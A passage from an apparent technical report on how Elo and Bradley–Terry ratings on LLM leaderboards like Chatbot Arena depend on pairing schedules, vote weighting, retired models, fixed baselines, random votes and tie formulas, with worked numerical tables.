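| 4 and 5 | 51% | 7 |
| 3 and 5 | 99% | 798 |

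The first three gaps put player 1 about 952 points above player 5, and the last puts player 3 about 798 above player 5. Player 1 therefore leads player 3 by only 154 points. That lead implies that player 1 would win 71% of games against player 3, but player 1 would actually win 99%.

The order is also wrong further down. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games but is rated 644 points lower. More data would only make this error look more certain. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and bootstrapped the ratings, player 2's interval was about 125 to 203 points above player 5, and player 3's was 726 to 813 points above.

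Real leaderboards compare many more pairs of models, so errors this large are unlikely. But the example shows that Elo-style ratings can get the order wrong however many votes are collected, contrary to a common defence of them. This happens even though the players have a consistent order, in which each player does at least as well as every lower-ranked player against any given opponent.

Tang and colleagues prove that ratings do put models in the same order as their average win rates when each model has a fixed chance of being drawn and the two sides of a battle are drawn independently. Every model then faces the same mix of opponents. A model's average win rate against that mix equals its average predicted win rate, which rises with its rating. A model with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher rating. Pairing all models equally often is a special case of this.

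Arena's raw votes do not meet this condition. In Tang and colleagues' data, the ratings of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models met each other more often than they would have if the pairs had been drawn independently.

### How much one vote reveals

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true, the choice of pairings affects only the precision of the estimated gaps. One vote carries p × (1 − p) units of information about the gap between two models, where p is the favourite's chance of winning. The estimated log-odds for a pair with n votes therefore have a variance of 1 / (n × p × (1 − p)).

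| Rating gap | Favourite's win rate | Information per vote | Votes needed to match one even battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 26 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 0.0010 | 251 |

When one model has a 99% chance of winning, a vote carries about one twenty-fifth as much information about the rating gap as a vote on an even match. The favourite's wins are so predictable that they barely change the estimate, and its losses would change it a lot but are rare.

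An experiment with AI judges shows a related problem with using a very strong model as everyone's opponent. Many automated benchmarks save money by comparing each model with only one reference opponent. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models in this role on 750 prompts. (Their "anchor" is a shared opponent, whereas a leaderboard's anchor is a model with a fixed rating.) They compared the ranking each opponent produced with one based on all possible pairs, using Kendall's correlation, which equals 1 when two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and fell to 0.818, the lowest of all, with o3, the strongest model.

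o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts show that o3 is strong but do not help to rank its opponents. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the two get different verdicts when each is compared with the reference opponent. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference opponent, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the best choice. Detecting that one model does better than another on 55% of informative prompts would take roughly 1,370 prompts with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark's 750.

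### Measuring a large gap through other models

Since votes on close matches are more informative, a leaderboard can often measure a large gap better by going through models in between. Suppose A is truly 800 points above Z, and the operator has N votes to spend. If all the votes go to A against Z, the variance of the estimated log-odds is

1 / (N × 0.0098) = 102 / N

Now suppose a model M is rated halfway between A and Z, 400 points from each. The operator uses half the votes to compare A with M and half to compare M with Z. Each vote carries 0.083 units of information, so the estimate of each gap has a variance of 24 / N. The A–Z gap is the sum of these two gaps. Because the two estimates are independent, their variances add to 48 / N.

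With k equal links, each link gets N / k votes, so the total variance is

k² / (N × p × (1 − p))

where p is now the favourite's win rate in a single link.

| Models in between | Gap per link | Variance | 95% margin with 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 102 / N | ±109 |
| 1 | 400 | 48 / N | ±75 |
| 2 | 267 | 62 / N | ±85 |
| 3 | 200 | 88 / N | ±101 |
| 7 | 100 | 278 / N | ±179 |

Placing one model, M, in between cuts the variance of the estimated gap by more than half because upsets become much more common. A would lose about ten of 1,000 direct battles. With 500 battles on each side of M instead, the favourite would lose about 45 on each side.

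Adding more models between the two soon makes the estimate of their gap less precise. The information per vote cannot rise above 0.25, but k², where k is the number of links, keeps growing because each link gets fewer votes and there are more errors to add up. The most efficient link spans about 417 points, a gap at which the favourite wins 92% of the time. For gaps below about 578 points, direct battles give a more precise estimate than going through an intermediate model, even a perfectly placed one.

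The theory of experimental design gives similar results for whole leaderboards. In *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) looked for schedules that minimise the joint uncertainty in all the ratings. They proved that if such a schedule uses as few pairs as possible, the models must form a single line, each meeting only the models next to it.

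Their condition determines when a line, in which only neighbours meet, is the best schedule for three models. If neighbours beat each other 75% of the time and Bradley–Terry is true, A beats C 90% of the time. One A–C vote then carries 0.09 units of information, and one vote between neighbours carries 0.1875. The condition multiplies 0.09 by the sum of 1/0.1875 over the two neighbouring pairs, which gives 0.96. Any value up to 1 means that A and C should never meet. If neighbours win only 60% of the time, the result is about 1.8, so some A–C battles are worthwhile. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) works out the best schedules for cases like this, where all three pairs receive votes.

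Often no model is rated halfway between a dominant model and an ordinary one. Suppose the leader is 800 points above the runner-up, which is 200 points above an ordinary model. Comparing the leader directly with the ordinary model estimates their 1,000-point gap with a variance of 318 / N. Comparing each of them with the runner-up instead lowers the variance to 215 / N if the votes are split equally, or to 155 / N if 81% of the votes compare the leader with the runner-up. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 800-point gap, and more votes between the runner-up and the ordinary model would not reduce that part.

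Bong and Rinaldo reach a compatible conclusion. In their general bound on rating errors, the effect of unequal strengths depends on the gaps between models that were compared with each other.

All these calculations assume that the formula is true, but the schedules they favour are the least likely to reveal that it is false. If each model meets only its neighbours in a line, the comparisons contain no loops, so the fit reproduces every observed win rate perfectly, even if the formula would fail badly for models further apart. In the example with model M, suppose that A beats Z in 98% of direct battles instead of 99%. The direct gap would be 676 points, but the route through M would still give 800. Increasing the number of votes from 1,000 to 100,000 narrows the margin through M from ±75 points to ±7.5, but the 124-point difference stays the same. Some direct battles between distant models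 are therefore worth including, even though they reduce precision, because they test the formula on which the scale depends.

### Third models that move a gap

Adding a model to a leaderboard can change the rating gap between two others, even if no one votes on that pair again. If Bradley–Terry's assumptions hold, the new battles only add information. Otherwise, the ratings are a compromise among results they can't all fit, and the new battles change that compromise.

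In the three-model example with equal pairing, A leads B by 149 points. Without C, the lead would be 191, the gap that matches A's 75% win rate over B. Suppose instead that the operator adds an exact copy of C and again pairs all models equally often:

| Models on the leaderboard | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| A and B | 191 |
| A, B and C | 149 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 127 |
| A, B and a very large number of copies of C | about 50 |

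A's results against B are the same in every row. Adding copies of C makes A's lead over B depend less on those results and more on how the two models perform against C, where A's 80% win rate is only slightly better than B's 75%. Removing B would also reduce A's lead over C, from 298 points to 241.

On a leaderboard full of old, weak models, a dominant model may beat its nearest rival easily while both win almost every battle against the rest. Its measured lead over that rival then depends heavily on tiny differences in how often the two lose to weak models. Those differences can have even more influence if the leaderboard includes several versions of one weak model.

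A third model can reverse the order of two others. In an example from Xing, A is truly the best of three models, followed by B and then C, but voters notice B's advantage over C much more readily than the other differences. In one setting, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted ratings put B about 21 points above A. Without C, A is about 70 points above B.

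Tang and colleagues' theorem still holds here, because B's average win rate (64%) is higher than A's (60%). When all pairs meet equally often, the ratings follow the order of average win rates. That order must match the head-to-head results if the winner of each pairing also does at least as well as the loser against every third model. Otherwise the two can differ, as they do here, where B loses to A but does much better against C.

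### Whether one pairing distribution is right

The oldest approach in automated benchmarks scores every model against the same opponent. Xu and colleagues tested this by ranking 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% kept the same position between any two rankings. There is no good reason to let any single opponent define the scale, and the evidence on o3 suggests that a dominant opponent is a particularly poor choice.

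Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin, in which every pair of models meets equally often. After a correction for answer length, their round-robin ranking agreed slightly better with Chatbot Arena's than the usual single-opponent ranking did (a Kendall correlation of 86.3% versus 82.1%). This is useful evidence, but it cannot establish that equal pairing is correct, because Arena's own ranking also depends on which models it pairs.

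LMSYS also targets a uniform distribution over pairs by default, and the next section covers how Arena reweights votes to approach it. Equal pairing treats all models alike and ranks them by their average win rate against the rest of the list, which is easy to interpret. But someone has to decide which models to list, and an operator who lists five versions of the same model gives that model five times the influence, as the copies of C show.

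An operator could address this by drawing each side of a battle in proportion to the models' real-world popularity. A set of duplicates would then count only as much as its combined share of users. A model's average win rate would describe how often people would prefer its answers to those of models in actual use, which is probably closer to what most readers want to know. But gaps would change whenever users switched models, even if the models themselves stayed the same. In the three-model example, if B had 60% of users and A and C had 20% each, A's lead over C would be 337 points. If B's share fell to 10% and A and C rose to 45% each, the lead would be 259. Reliable usage figures are also hard to obtain.

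Pairing models with near-equal opponents, as chess tournaments often do, makes good use of votes for ranking close competitors. But it is the least reliable way to measure the distance between the top and bottom of the list, because that distance becomes a sum of many small gaps, with no direct results to check it against. In the example, this pairing method gives a gap of 382 points between two models whose results against each other imply 241.

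No distribution of pairings is right for every purpose. For a general ranking, equal pairing over a published list of current models, with near-duplicates grouped together, seems the most defensible. For a claim that one model is far ahead of another, the best evidence is the win rate in battles between the two, which does not depend on any third model. An operator could also refit the ratings with two or three different pair weightings and publish the range. If a dominant model's lead over an ordinary one moved from 800 points to 650, readers would know that at least 150 points of the lead depended on the choice of pairings.

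## How leaderboards choose, weight and retire pairings

Arena tries to rate models as if every pair met equally often, but its pairings are far from even. It shows new and leading models more often and stops showing many old ones. An operator can compensate by choosing the next pair carefully or by giving some votes more weight. These methods work well for models of similar strength, but weighting can make a dominant model's rating much less stable.

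### The active sampling rule

By January 2024, LMSYS was already favouring battles between models of similar strength, because their results are the hardest to predict. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS proposed a formal rule for choosing the next pair:

chance of choosing a pair ∝ √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v measures how much the results vary from vote to vote. The first square root is the current uncertainty about the pair's win rate, and the second is the uncertainty after one more vote. The rule therefore favours the pairs whose uncertainty would fall most with one more vote.

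In a simplified version, v is p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's win rate:

| Favourite's win rate | Votes so far | Relative chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.006 |

With the same number of votes, an even pair is five times as likely to be chosen as a pair with a 99% favourite. But if the lopsided pair has 100 votes and the even pair has 1,000, the lopsided pair is six times as likely to be chosen. Over a long run, the lopsided pair would receive about half as many votes as the even one.

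The simplified rule fails when a model has won every vote against an opponent. The estimated variance is then zero, so the rule would never choose that pair again, and the model would have no chance to lose to that opponent. An operator can prevent this by giving every pair a minimum chance of being chosen. LMSYS's confidence intervals for win rates also assume such a minimum.

To test the rule, LMSYS fitted ratings to real votes and used them to simulate new ones. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a chosen precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairing, or 54% more. Estimating the ratings took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing, or only 5% more. LMSYS designed the rule to estimate each pair's win rate separately, whereas a rating combines results from many pairs.

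### Weights that imitate equal pairing

LMSYS also proposed correcting for uneven pairings after the votes are in by weighting each vote by 1/P, where P is the chance of choosing that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance of being chosen would count ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance.

In the three-model example from the previous section, if A and C meet in 10% of battles and the two neighbouring pairs in 45% each, an unweighted fit puts A 349 points above C. With the weights, each vote between A and C counts 4.5 times as much as a vote between neighbours, and the gap falls to 298 points, the same as under equal pairing.

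In July 2025, Arena introduced what it called an improved version, which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. Arena wanted the leaderboard to represent all models equally, because new models have had little time to collect votes and retired models can no longer collect any.

The drawback is wider confidence intervals, so Arena expected more ties in the rankings, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as the one for vision.

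The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena sets. This is too strong, because weights can correct for pairs that are rarely compared but not for pairs that are never compared, such as a model retired in 2023 and one released in 2026. Even where weights remove bias in the long run, they can add a lot of random error.

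### When a few votes carry most of the weight

This random error is largest when a dominant model has a few votes in a rarely chosen pair. Suppose a model has been compared with one opponent 990 times, winning 980 and losing ten, and with another opponent of the same strength only ten times. If the weights give both pairs equal influence, each vote in the rare pair counts 99 times as much as a vote in the common one.

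| Record against the rare opponent | Lead with equal votes | Lead with equal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 798 | 918 |
| 9–1 | 782 | 494 |

The one extra loss lowers the lead by 17 points without weights and by 424 with them. A model that truly wins 99% of its battles has about a 10% chance of losing at least one of ten, so the extra loss could be due to luck.

The closed-form interval that Arena has used since July 2025 would run from about 797 to 1,039 points for the first record and from 180 to 808 for the second. The interval is narrower when the ten votes in the rare pair happen to include no loss, although the pair's true loss rate is just as hard to estimate.

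Weights also give more influence to unusual or dishonest votes. In the Chatbot Arena data that Huang and colleagues analysed, two votes decided first place, and both were losses by GPT-4 to much weaker models. If a leaderboard rarely pairs models so far apart in strength, reweighting makes these upsets count for even more.

Capping the weights would limit the damage. If no vote could count more than ten times as much as another, the two leads in the example would be 813 and 691 points. The fit would no longer exactly match the result of equal pairing, but for a dominant model that trade-off seems worthwhile. A leaderboard could also publish the largest weights and the ratings calculated without them.

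### Proximity sampling in Inclusion Arena

Inclusion Arena, which collects votes inside consumer apps, concentrates its battles on close matches. It first finds a new model's approximate place with a binary search (Wang, He and colleagues, *Inclusion Arena*, 2025). The new model plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of them, it next plays the middle model of the upper half; otherwise, it plays the middle model of the lower half. The search stops when the results are close to even or fewer than three models remain. The new model's win rate against its last opponent, together with that opponent's rating, determines its starting rating.

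A dominant model would win every round and finish the search at the top. But if it won all its battles in the final round, the Elo formula could not give it a finite starting rating.

After placement, proximity sampling matches each model with others whose ratings are within a set threshold of its own, giving priority to those that have had few comparisons. If too few models fall within the threshold, the system uses the closest ones instead. A dominant model therefore still gets opponents, but its battles remain lopsided.

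Wang and colleagues tested proximity sampling with 100 simulated models rated between 400 and 1,400. A threshold of about 150 points gave the most accurate ratings and rankings. In a separate calculation, proximity sampling gave ratings with a total variance 37% lower than random pairing did with 10,000 battles, and 32% lower with a million. Both results assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is true.

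Proximity sampling did less well in a test on real votes. Wang and colleagues replayed about 1.09 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, leaving out ties. With narrow thresholds, proximity sampling did worse than Arena's own pairings because too few battles linked distant models. It caught up only at a threshold of about 250 points, where it used more than 56% of the votes. At its best, it saved some data, reaching a typical error of 3.07 points with 66% of the votes, while Arena's own pairings needed 75% to reach 3.00.

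These errors measure how far the method's ratings are from those fitted to all of the same votes, so the replay shows how quickly the method reproduces Arena's ratings but cannot show whether the large gaps between them are correct.

With a 150-point threshold, a 1,000-point gap between the top and bottom of the list has to be measured through at least seven links. If the fit overstates each of seven links by 10 points, the total is 70 points too large. Random error also adds up. If 1,000 votes are divided equally among the links, the 95% margin for the whole gap is about ±164 points through seven equal links and ±96 through two. A threshold that works well for the ranking as a whole is therefore too narrow for measuring one large gap.

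Wang and colleagues present evidence that chains of comparisons are safer to rely on in their platform, Inclusion Arena, than in Chatbot Arena. They fitted a model that gives each competitor two numbers instead of one, which allows for rock-paper-scissors patterns. The second number varied less in Inclusion Arena's data than in Chatbot Arena's, which suggests that a single rating describes Inclusion Arena's results better. But 98% of Inclusion Arena's comparisons came from one app, so the finding may not apply to leaderboards with more varied prompts.

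Proximity sampling limits how much a single surprising vote can change a rating. When two models are within 150 points of each other, the favourite's predicted win rate is at most 70%, so an upset has a surprise of at most 0.70, compared with 0.99 when they are 800 points apart. Wang and colleagues argue that this also makes ratings harder to manipulate, because an attacker would need many more false votes.

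### Unequal sampling on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some developers' models appeared in far more battles than others. The researchers combined several datasets covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They acknowledge in the paper that several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that had submitted models to Arena.

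Their estimates of how much of Arena's data different groups received were:

| Group | Share of data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.9% |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Proprietary models, which only their developers control, received the remaining 61.4%, including OpenAI's and Google's shares.

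Singh and colleagues also measured how often single models appeared. The highest share of battles for one model on any one day was 34% for a model from Google or OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These figures come from about 5,800 battles collected between January and March 2025, or about 65 a day if spread evenly. With so few battles a day, choosing each developer's busiest day probably overstates the differences, but a tenfold difference is hard to attribute to chance alone.

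The paper found no sign that Arena was using the active sampling rule from 2024 and recommended that it start. The rule would direct votes to uncertain pairs regardless of who made the models. Given the 5% saving in LMSYS's own test, it would mainly improve fairness and transparency and make the ratings only slightly more precise.

More battles also give a developer more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, using training mixes with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested each version on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a total gain of about 204 Elo points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena-style prompts. Part of a model's lead on the leaderboard could therefore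 come from training on similar prompts.

### Retired models

Arena retires models because developers shut old ones down and because it does not have enough votes to keep testing every model. Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues examined, 205 had almost disappeared from battles without an announcement. Arena's official list of retired models had 47 names. Retirement affected 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

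Votes on retired models still affect the ratings. In August 2025, Arena explained that it includes these battles because they provide information about the models that remain on the leaderboard. But the results reflect the prompts people wrote at the time, and the mix of prompts has changed. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025.

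A simulation tested how retiring a model could distort ratings when the mix of tasks changes. Four models played 1,000 battles mostly on one type of task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first type but only 20% on the second. When all four models took part throughout, the fitted ratings reflected both types of task. When D was retired halfway through, A and D fell in the ranking, while B and C rose.

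In a simplified calculation where B and D meet equally often on each task, B wins 55% of their battles overall and leads by 35 points. If D retires after the first task, B's recorded win rate stays at 90%, which corresponds to a 382-point lead. Few real models are likely to reverse positions so sharply, so the simulation shows what could happen but doesn't measure the error on Arena.

A new dominant model and one retired years earlier may never have faced the same prompts or the same opponents. The rating gap between them then depends on a chain of models that overlapped in time, each compared on the prompts in use at the time. More battles for the new model don't add data to the older comparisons in that chain.

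In a second simulation, seven models with true ratings from 1,000 to 1,450 played 2,000 battles. The fit put all seven in the right order when every pair could meet, but put four in the wrong order when only some pairs could. These errors came from imprecision. Because the simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, more votes would eventually have corrected the order as long as the comparison graph stayed connected. In the first simulation, by contrast, the rating gap would settle on a different value.

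Singh and colleagues warn that retiring models could split Arena's comparison graph into separate pieces, leaving the rating gaps between models in different pieces undetermined. They do not show that this has happened. A complete split seems unlikely, because new models usually meet older ones before those retire and Arena keeps the old votes. Weak links between generations are a more realistic concern, and to avoid them Singh and colleagues recommend retiring the bottom 30% of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models separately.

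### Arena's reply and the policies that followed

The paper's best-known criticism concerned private testing. Developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best, and Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company answered this and other points:

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
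| Open models receive little data | Official figures from April 2025 give them 40.9% |
| Private testing can add about 100 points | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of ratings; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades with new votes |
| Two identical submissions received different ratings | Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is normal noise |
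| Large developers get special access | Any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows; Cohere tested nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI |
| The private-testing policy was undisclosed | The policy has been public since 1 March 2024 |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | The test used Arena-Hard and an AI judge, not Arena's human votes |
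| Some developers' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often, regardless of developer, to improve the user experience |

The paper and LMArena barely disagree about the share of data for open models. Adding the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. The 8.8% figure that LMArena disputed covers only fully open-source models.

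LMArena's estimate that private testing inflates ratings by 11 points is plausible for ordinary models. If a developer tested 50 identical versions of a model that wins half its battles, each with 3,000 votes, the highest rating would be about 14 points too high on average. For a model that wins 99% of its battles, it would be roughly 80 points too high, because each version's rating would depend on only about 30 losses. Fresh votes would remove the bias in both cases, but the dominant model would need many more of them to reach the same precision.

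In its early policy, LMSYS (2024) explained that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and see the results in private, but did not mention that they could test many versions at once. LMArena promised to make this explicit.

A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June. From 1 July 2025, LMArena planned to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, up from about 20%. Outsiders could then count how often each pair of models had met and try different weights.

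In September 2025, Arena began labeling privately tested models "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes after their public release. If readers notice the label, it addresses the bias from choosing the best version.

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena typically gives public models equal chances of appearing but may show new or leading ones more often. A later version keeps the general exception for user experience but doesn't mention new or leading models. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include a model that is not on the leaderboard.

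Under both 2026 versions, Arena may also retire a model if, for example, it is no longer available, a newer one in the same series exists, or several developers offer better models for less. Neither version includes the separate retirement quotas or the fixed limit on private model versions that Singh and colleagues proposed. Arena promises to release only portions of the data, which makes the actual pairings harder to check than under the 2025 commitment.

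### Leaderboards with one fixed baseline

Some automated leaderboards do not need to choose pairings because they compare every model with the same opponent, called the baseline. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's documentation, the first version of Arena-Hard takes its 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo judges each model's answers against those of the baseline, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.

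With this design, adding or retiring other models leaves a model's score unchanged. But the score becomes uninformative once a model beats the baseline nearly every time. This is called saturation. The table shows what to expect on 500 prompts if each comparison is a simple win or loss:

| True lead over the baseline | Expected losses | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45 | Almost 0% |
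| 800 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1,200 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 1,600 | 0.05 | 95% |

Two models that lead a fixed baseline by 1,200 and 1,600 points would probably both get perfect or nearly perfect scores against it on 500 prompts. In a direct comparison on the same prompts, the stronger model would win about 455 times, which would make the difference between them obvious. Adding prompts to the baseline comparison would help only slowly, because the stronger model would lose to the baseline about once in 10,000 prompts.

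A judge that awards partial credit can delay saturation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists 72 models scored from 0 to 1 against GPT-4-0314. The highest average was 0.79, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the tenth-highest was 0.67, which still left room for improvement. Because these averages are not win rates, converting them to Elo gaps would be misleading.

Switching to a newer baseline gives top models room to score higher again. The second version of Arena-Hard appears to use OpenAI's o3-mini. In September 2025 results on Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, o3-mini scores exactly 50, as a baseline would against itself. Newer models already score well above it. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* lists 16 models with an average score of 66% and a top score of 86%. If the top score is a win rate, it corresponds to a lead of about 318 rating points over the baseline.

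Replacing the baseline changes every score, even if the models and prompts stay the same. If the new baseline is 400 points stronger than the old one, a model that beat the old baseline 95% of the time would beat the new one about 66% of the time. A model level with the old baseline would drop from 50% to 9%, and one 400 points below it would drop from 9% to 1%. The change makes strong models easier to tell apart but weak models harder to tell apart.

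To put old and new scores on one scale, an operator needs to know the gap between the two baselines. Comparing them directly works if they are close in strength. If the new one wins 499 of 500 prompts, the estimated gap is 1,079 points and depends on a single loss. The operator would do better to run several models of intermediate strength against both baselines before retiring the old one.

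## Where the rating formula misjudges lopsided pairs

Elo-style ratings use a logistic curve on which every 400 points of lead cuts a model's odds of losing by a factor of ten, without limit. Real votes depart from this curve at large leads because some people click carelessly, some prompts are too easy to reveal a difference between two models, and many votes are ties. These effects take only a few points off the measured gap between two similar models but can take hundreds off the gap between a dominant model and an ordinary one.

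### Votes cast at random

Suppose a share α of all votes is random and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The favourite's win rate is then

P = α/2 + (1 − α) × p

where p is the win rate that the true ratings imply. If 5% of votes are random, even a model that always gives the better answer loses half of those, or 2.5% of its battles. Its win rate cannot exceed 97.5%, so a direct comparison can never show a gap of more than 636 points.

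| True gap | Measured with 1% random votes | With 5% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 198 | 188 | 176 |
| 400 | 392 | 361 | 327 |
| 800 | 729 | 579 | 481 |
| 1,200 | 888 | 630 | 508 |
| No limit | 920 | 636 | 512 |

If 5% of votes are random, a true gap of 200 points shrinks by 12 points and a true gap of 800 shrinks by 221. The measured gap therefore depends on which models are compared. For two models 800 points apart, direct battles give a gap of 579 points, while comparing each with a model halfway between them gives 361 + 361 = 722.

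The formula comes from *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023), which calls the random element luck. Jerdee and Newman found more upsets than differences in strength could explain in many human and animal hierarchies, but little sign of these extra upsets in sports and games. Some votes on Arena are evidently random too, since Arena filters out people whose votes look arbitrary. If such a filter cut random votes from 5% to 1%, the measured lead of a model with a true lead of 1,200 points would rise from 630 to 888.

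An operator could include α in the fit, but a dominant model's own record cannot determine it. A 97–3 record fits very different combinations equally well:

| Assumed share of random votes | Gap implied by a 97–3 record |
|---|---|
| 0% | 604 |
| 2% | 672 |
| 4% | 791 |
| 5% | 911 |
| 6% | No finite estimate |

An operator has to estimate α from other data, for example by occasionally pairing a normal answer with a garbled one and counting how often people vote for the garbled one.

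### Prompts that do not separate the models

Easy prompts lead to the same arithmetic. Suppose half of all prompts are so easy that each answer is equally likely to win, and a model wins 99% of the battles on the other half. Its overall win rate is

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 99% = 74.5%

which corresponds to a lead of 186 points. On the harder prompts alone, the lead is 798. Even if the model won every battle on a hard prompt, its overall lead could not exceed 191 points.

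Unlike random votes, votes on easy prompts contain useful information. The overall gap reflects how little someone who mostly asks easy questions would gain from switching to the stronger model, but it badly understates the gain for someone who only asks hard ones.

In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. Arena selects them for specificity and depth of reasoning, and reports that they separate models more sharply. If a model won 90% of its battles against a rival on these prompts and 60% on all others, it would lead that rival by 382 points on the expert leaderboard and by 82 overall.

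A dominant model's overall lead depends mostly on the prompts where its advantage is smallest. Suppose it wins 99.9% of battles on nine-tenths of prompts and 60% on the remaining tenth. Its overall win rate is 95.9%, which gives it a lead of 548 points. If its win rate on the larger group fell to 99%, its lead on those prompts would shrink by about 400 points, but its overall lead would shrink by only 33. If its win rate on the smaller group rose from 60% to 70% instead, its overall lead would grow by about 50 points.

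### Two formulas for ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win, so a model that never loses but ties 10% of its battles scores 95%, which gives it a lead of 512 points.

Statisticians have long had formulas that predict ties as a separate outcome. As in Zermelo's algorithm, let each model have a positive number π, so that without ties the ratio of two models' numbers is the odds of one beating the other. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that voters cannot tell two answers apart when the difference they perceive is below a threshold:

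P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + ν π_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) π_A π_B / ((π_A + ν π_B)(ν π_A + π_B))

The constant ν is at least 1, and a larger ν means more ties. The Davidson model, from 1970, gives ties a weight based on the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

Here ν can be any positive number. If equal models tie 20% of the time, ν is 1.5 in the Rao–Kupper model and 0.5 in the Davidson model. The two then make very different predictions for lopsided pairs:

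| True gap | Rao–Kupper: ties | Rao–Kupper: losses | Davidson: ties | Davidson: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 400 | 6.8% | 6.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 0.8% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 1,200 | 0.08% | 0.07% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Under Rao–Kupper, a dominant model ties only slightly more often than it loses. Under Davidson, it ties five times for every loss at 800 points and about 16 times at 1,200. A record with several ties and no losses therefore suggests a larger lead under Davidson. For a model with 90 wins, ten ties and no losses against one opponent, the estimates are:

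| Treatment of ties | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 1.5 | 461 |
| Half a win each | 512 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 684 |

### How well the tie formulas fit Arena votes

Siavash Ameli and three colleagues tested both formulas in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. Their data covered about 1.37 million Arena battles between 3,455 distinct pairs drawn from 129 models, and 20.4% of the battles were ties. They compared 30 configurations of the Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models.

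A single ν for the whole leaderboard worked poorly. According to the conference slides, the original Rao–Kupper model had a prediction error of 10% to 20%. The researchers then let the tendency to tie vary between pairs by giving each leaderboard model up to 20 extra parameters. The table shows typical errors in the predicted number of wins and ties per pair, with more weight on pairs that met often. For the last two columns, the researchers fitted each statistical model to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest.

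| Model | Wins, full data | Ties, full data | Wins, held-out data | Ties, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ties as half-wins | 29.7 | – | 27.4 | – |
| Rao–Kupper, one ν | 48.2 | 103.5 | 54.5 | 67.4 |
| Davidson, one ν | 51.0 | 109.8 | 54.7 | 70.0 |
| Rao–Kupper, 10 tie parameters per model | 34.1 | 23.1 | 26.3 | 32.1 |
| Rao–Kupper, 20 tie parameters per model | 34.3 | 16.8 | 29.0 | 66.4 |

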